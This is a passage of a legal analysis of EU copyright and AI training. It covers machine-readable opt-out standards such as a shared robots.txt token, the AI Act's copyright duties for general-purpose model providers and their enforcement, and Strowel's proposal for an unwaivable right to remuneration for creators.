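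There were several candidates for a machine-readable opt-out. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) and a newer scheme, TDM·AI, exist specifically for opt-outs under Article 4(3). C2PA and the photo-metadata scheme IPTC PLUS include opt-outs among other functions. In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare introduced an extension of robots.txt with separate categories for AI training, AI input and search. In December a group of mainly American publishers and network companies followed with Really Simple Licensing, which can also be used to state a price.

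These schemes use different vocabularies, and a crawler can't reliably obey a refusal of "AI training" if nobody agrees on what the term includes. The AI Preferences group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, was meant to supply shared definitions. Keller, who co-edits the group's vocabulary draft, reported in December 2025 that the work had largely stalled since the summer. Only two terms remained in the draft, and neither was close to consensus.

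Large AI companies then moved ahead with a simpler idea. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft to the IETF group that would add one shared name to robots.txt. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, reproduces an example from it:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This refuses training on the whole site except the press kit. Site owners would no longer need to track each company's own signal, but they have to add the new lines because no existing rule counts as the shared preference. The companies will also apply it differently. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google's version will also cover grounding, where Gemini retrieves pages to answer a question. Microsoft will stop treating two older tags as AI opt-outs on 1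 March 2027, so sites that rely on them must switch.

Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, stresses that the four companies have given different timelines and that publishers depend on their cooperation. Publishers do depend on it under the technical standard, but less so under EU law. If a court accepts the signal as a machine-readable reservation, a company that ignores it loses the protection of Article 4, regardless of what the company has promised. The companies' public support might help rightholders, since it would be hard for a company to call a signal unreadable after announcing that its crawlers will read it.

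The new signal is still tied to a location, so it does little for individual creators whose work appears on other people's sites. Strowel's infrastructure is aimed more directly at them. Keller sees a danger in the commercial alternatives. He fears that without shared and openly governed standards, a new layer of intermediaries will use opt-outs to charge for access to the open web. His concern about governance resembles Strowel's criticism of the closed systems of the 1990s.

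### One photograph on two websites

Suppose a photographer sells a picture through an agency whose terms say, in plain English, that nobody may mine the site's images to train AI. The agency uses no other signal. A blogger copies the picture without permission to a blog that has no opt-out. A company then crawls both sites to train an image generator.

For the agency's copy, the result depends on the court and the date. The Danish approach would probably favour the photographer. Under the Hamburg appeal court's test, she would have struggled in 2021, although these terms are clearer than those in Kneschke's case. Today she would have a much better chance if she can show that software could find the sentence and act on it. Szpunar would ask whether current crawlers reliably understand it.

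The copy on the blog is a harder case. The photographer can argue that Article 4(3) refers to the use of works, not of websites, and that she has reserved that use. The company can reply that its crawler found no reservation on the blog and couldn't automatically connect the picture with the agency's terms. The company probably has the better argument under the Hamburg reasoning. The lawful access requirement is unlikely to help her either if Szpunar is right that it concerns obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, since an ordinary blog doesn't look like one.

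Metadata in the image file would improve her position if it survived the copying. If it did not, the company could still recognise the picture by comparing it with a register of reserved works, a check that Strowel's infrastructure could make possible. But Article 4(3) does not clearly oblige a miner to consult such a register. Until lawmakers or the Court of Justice decide whether a reservation covers every copy of a work, one unauthorised copy may make it ineffective.

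## The AI Act's copyright duties and Strowel's proposed right to payment

Authors can rarely tell whether AI developers have respected their opt-outs. The AI Act addresses this with two duties on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Article 53(1)(c) requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting opt-outs. Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. Neither duty requires providers to pay authors, so Strowel's 2025 article proposes a separate right to payment.

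### What providers must do

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2025, as Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) notes. They also bind providers of open-source models, according to the European Copyright Society, but models that serve only scientific research fall outside the Act.

In its January 2025 opinion, which Strowel signed, the society reads the first duty broadly, as requiring providers to keep their policy up to date, act on it and publish it. It argues that everyone must be able to read the policy because point (c), unlike Article 53(1)(a) on technical documentation, does not limit disclosure to authorities that request it. But point (d) suggests the opposite. It expressly requires providers to make the training summary "publicly available", and lawmakers could have used the same words for the policy. The society has a stronger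 case that the policy must work in practice, because point (c) requires providers to "identify and comply with" opt-outs.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers providers a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission* explains that signatories must maintain a copyright policy and make someone responsible for it, but are only encouraged to publish a summary. This is weaker than the society's reading. Signatories also promise not to bypass paywalls or use pirated content, and their crawlers must obey robots.txt and other recognised opt-outs. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* also lists commitments to safeguard against infringing outputs and provide a contact point for complaints.

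Signing the Code has limited legal effect. The European Commission states in the Code that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, and show compliance with the AI Act in another way.

The Commission published a mandatory template for the summary in the same month. Providers describe their main sources, including public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped material, they list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, while smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains. Providers also describe the measures they took to respect opt-outs.

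The society had argued that the summary should show how and when providers respected opt-outs. The template covers the "how" in general terms, but it does not let an author check what happened to a particular work. A novelist with a small website would probably not find it among the listed domains, and the company could still have used her stories.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce both duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Three weeks later, the office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that providers of models already on the market before 2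 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108*, the AI Office monitors whether providers have fulfilled the two duties but does not assess their training data work by work. It can therefore object to a missing summary without deciding whether a company lawfully copied a given novel.

Authors have no obvious way to bring a case to the office either. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a public complaint tool for infringements by providers of AI systems under the office's supervision. Companies that build on a provider's model can complain about that provider through a separate channel. The public tool was evidently not designed for authors, though an author might argue that it covers a company that offers both a model and a chatbot.

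Authors can still sue for copyright infringement, as GEMA did, but the European Copyright Society finds that they lack a private claim for breach of the AI Act's own duties. It suggests looking at competition law, where a finding of unlawful conduct can lead to damages claims. The analogy is imperfect because a cartel's customers can point to an inflated price, whereas it is hard to say what an author loses through a vague summary. A presumption that the company used her work unless it proves otherwise might help her more.

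In 2024 João Pedro Quintais, an Amsterdam copyright scholar, described the Act's failure to cover dataset makers as a major loophole. The first draft of the Code would have committed signatories to checking whether outside dataset suppliers had respected opt-outs. The final version dropped this measure, and its commitment on opt-outs concerns crawling by signatories or on their behalf. A company that downloads a ready-made dataset may therefore follow the Code without learning which works in it had been opted out.

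### Models trained outside the EU

Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, providers who sell models in the EU should respect EU copyright law wherever the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage by training in a country with weaker rules. Copyright, however, is territorial. According to Poesen (2025), in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*, the starting point under the EU's conflict-of-laws rules is the law of the country where the training and development happened.

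Quintais (2024), in *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, objects that a recital cannot create duties, yet this one extends Article 53(1)(c) to copying abroad. He adds that if a company copies and trains entirely in the United States, selling the model in Belgium does not make the earlier copying an infringement of Belgian copyright. At most the company would breach the AI Act, and Quintais finds it odd to punish a provider for breaking EU copyright rules that never applied to it. He accepts that EU law applies if part of the mining, most notably web scraping, has a clear link to the EU.

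Eleonora Rosati, another copyright scholar, has argued that copying essential to a model is part of a single process, to which EU law can apply once the model is available in the EU. Quintais replies that both copyright law and the AI Act treat training and marketing as separate acts. Martin Senftleben, who signed the society's opinion alongside Strowel, describes the Act in *Removing Copyright Obstacles to AI Training While Ensuring Author Remuneration* as imposing a market ban on AI systems trained without complying with EU requirements, including respect for opt-outs.

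Quintais's argument is persuasive on copyright but weaker against a product rule. The EU regularly sets conditions for goods made elsewhere, and it could require developers to prove, as a condition of sale, that they respected opt-outs. But lawmakers put the clearest statement of this condition in a recital. The society writes in its opinion that the recital "arguably goes beyond" the provision it supports. The opinion adds little independent support for Quintais's view, because it cites his post and he helped draft it.

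The Munich ruling against OpenAI could give authors another argument, but only if they can prove that a model memorised their work. If a model that has memorised a song contains a copy of it, storing or distributing that model in the EU may infringe copyright there, wherever it was trained.

### Why Strowel wants a right to payment

Strowel's sole-authored Pin Code article describes the two AI Act duties briefly in a footnote and proposes a "dual rights system". Creators would keep their exclusive rights, and better rights metadata would make those rights easier to exercise. Authors and performers would also receive an unwaivable right to remuneration, managed by collecting societies.

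Strowel begins his case with the needs of AI developers, whose generative models depend on varied, high-quality human work. Cheap AI-generated material, or "AI slop", is spreading online and competing with the people who produce that work. Strowel cites press reports from 2024 about AI-written articles in Google News and on the publishing platform Medium. If creators earn less and produce less, future models will have to be trained increasingly on the output of earlier ones. Strowel concludes that paying creators is fair to them and also in the AI industry's interest.

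The evidence on earnings is mixed. Strowel cites research that found falling demand for writing and coding jobs prone to automation. He also reproduces survey data on the earnings of self-employed British authors and artists from 2006 to 2024, and acknowledges that AI might worsen a decline already under way. If so, a payment for AI training would address only one cause of the problem. On the industry's ability to pay, he cites his 2025 book with François Wéry on the surge in AI investment since ChatGPT's release, although companies that attract investment are not necessarily profitable.

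Strowel wants the right to payment to be unwaivable because creators can sign away their exclusive rights by contract. Suppose an illustrator sells all her rights to a publisher for a flat fee, and the publisher later licenses its archive to an AI company. The exclusive right works as intended, but the publisher gets the money. An unwaivable right to payment would leave the illustrator with a claim against the AI company, normally exercised through a collecting society.

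EU law already has a model for Strowel's proposed right to payment. As IViR, the University of Amsterdam's information law institute, points out, authors and performers have an unwaivable right to equitable remuneration for rentals of their work. Strowel adds that Spanish, German and Belgian law combine exclusive and remuneration rights for certain other uses. But publishers could respond to the new right by offering creators lower fees, so part of the new income might replace what creators earn now.

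The opinion he signed in January 2025 does not go as far. It relies on Article 18 of the CDSM Directive, which entitles authors and performers to appropriate and proportionate remuneration when they license or transfer their rights. It asks the EU to examine remuneration rights alongside other options, such as contributions to cultural funds. It also warns that each creator's share might be very small. If a scheme raised €300 million a year for three million people, the average payment would be €100.

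### Does AI need new human work?

The fear that models will get worse when trained on other models' output comes largely from a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, which Strowel cites. They trained each new generation of models on output from the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations grew steadily worse, an effect known as model collapse.

Whether models collapse depends heavily on how developers handle their data. In a 2024 paper that Strowel also cites, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models deteriorated when synthetic data replaced the original data at each generation, but avoided collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside the original human data. Accumulation is closer to actual practice because developers keep their old datasets.

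Later work has not removed the concern entirely. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed for a simplified class of models that even a small share of poor synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving performance. In 2025 Feiyang Kang and colleagues found that, with large datasets, language models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds natural text reached the same accuracy in predicting text five to ten times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Rephrased text caused no decline at the scales they studied, but training on textbook-style material written entirely by a model produced some signs of collapse.

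These findings weaken Strowel's first premise. They suggest that developers mostly need to keep the human work they already have and select synthetic data carefully. New human work still matters for recent events, new styles and languages with little text online, but it is much less clear that models would deteriorate without it. If creators write with AI, their work may also become more uniform, and paying them would not restore the variety Strowel wants to protect.

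The industry's self-interest is also an incomplete argument for a compulsory right. If developers needed new work badly enough, they would have reason to buy it voluntarily, and some already do. Strowel could answer that each company would prefer its rivals to pay for a supply of work that all of them can scrape. That is a collective action problem, but its size depends on how much new work training requires. The fairness argument, which the society bases on Article 18, does not depend on model collapse.

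### Three ways to collect the money

Strowel considers three routes, which differ in what triggers the payment and in how much control rightholders keep.

| Route | What triggers payment | Who sets the price | Can a rightholder refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | Training on protected works | The law or a public authority | No |
| Output-based levy | Offering AI-generated content commercially | The law or a public authority | No; payment does not depend on which works the developer used |
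| Extended collective licence | Training under an agreement with a collecting society | Negotiation | Yes, by withdrawing |

Under a statutory licence, developers may train without asking permission but have to pay. Strowel cites work that Christophe Geiger, a law professor, wrote with Vincenzo Iaia. Geiger wants such a licence to replace the opt-out, which he argues often fails to benefit creators, according to Infojustice. In *EU Copyright Needs Reform to Spur Fair AI*, he proposes tying the payment to a work's actual or potential economic value, with independent authorities monitoring the amount so that it does not shut out start-ups. He would also redistribute some of the money to niche creators.

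Strowel wants to keep exclusive rights, so a general statutory licence does not suit his dual system. If the law allowed everyone to train for a fee, a novelist could not refuse to have her books used. The licence would be compatible with exclusive rights if it covered only works that nobody had reserved, which developers can currently mine for free under Article 4. Reserved works would still require permission, and the author would keep a share of any licence fee.

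Senftleben proposed an output-based levy in 2023. It would compensate human authors for income they lose to machine-made substitutes, with collecting societies using the money for social and cultural funds. Its practical advantage over a payment for training is that it applies to services sold in the EU, so it largely avoids the dispute over Recital 106, and nobody has to prove which works a model was trained on. But it also weakens the link between payment and use, because the funds may support artists whose work was never used for training and leave out authors whose work was.

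Under an extended collective licence, a collecting society negotiates for its members and the law extends the agreement to other rightholders unless they withdraw. Spain's culture ministry proposed such a licence for GPAI training in a November 2024 draft, which Strowel cites, but withdrew it in early 2025 after creators opposed it. Other collective schemes could meet similar resistance. Strowel acknowledges that some collecting societies have suffered from poor transparency, inefficiency and even corruption, and he wants better governance to accompany the new right.

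An economic study for the European Parliament (2025) favours the statutory licence. Under most of its assumptions, a compulsory licence with a royalty set by a regulator leaves society better off than the realistic alternatives. Voluntary licensing risks high transaction costs and too little training data. The study supports Strowel's view that payment can encourage new work, but finds that users, rather than AI companies, would ultimately bear most of the cost. A right to payment may therefore transfer less money from technology companies to artists than its supporters expect.

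### Objections from developers and rightholders

Opponents of a new payment often start with the cost of access to data. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out because it means developers need not license every item. He also argues that copyright still protects authors when a model produces an infringing output. His first point is an argument against individual licences, but a much weaker one against a levy, which requires no item-by-item negotiation. His second point does not address economic substitution, and neither did Strowel's 2021 test.

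Some rightholders also object to compulsory payment, but because they would lose the power to refuse or to bargain for a better price. GESAC (2026), which represents authors' societies, wants EU legislation on generative AI but no extension of copyright exceptions to new uses. For research, it recommends collective licensing. Its members would administer many of these licences, so they have an interest in that solution, just as Meta has an interest in free access.

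*A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?*, a post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, distinguishes training from retrieval. A model learns from billions of items, and nobody can reliably measure what each one contributed, so individual licences for training are unworkable. When a chatbot retrieves an article to answer a question, however, the source is often traceable and the publisher can block access, so licensing suits that use much better. This distinction supports a collective payment for training, but it also suggests that Strowel's right need not replace the deals news publishers make for retrieval.

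### The reform debate in 2026

In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on copyright and generative AI. Members called for EU copyright law to apply to all generative models on the EU market, wherever they were trained. They also called for greater transparency and for fair remuneration, which Strowel seeks too. But they rejected a global licence that would let developers train in return for a flat-rate payment, which was close to the preferred option in the Parliament's own economic study.

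The Commission is reviewing the CDSM Directive and, separately, considering a targeted law on AI and other copyright matters. Its call for evidence ran from 13 May to 25 June. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reports that the questions include whether rightholders get enough information about training data and whether licensing needs further support. According to the American technology think tank ITIF's *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026), the initiative could include mandatory remuneration. A legislative proposal could follow in early 2027.

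The Court of Justice may rule on some of these issues first. Besides *Like Company*, two more Hungarian cases on generative AI and copyright are pending there, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026). Judges can decide whether training needs permission, but a new levy or an unwaivable right to payment for training would almost certainly need legislation. The CDSM Directive took nearly five years from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws. At that pace, a proposal in early 2027 would take effect in the member states around the end of 2031.
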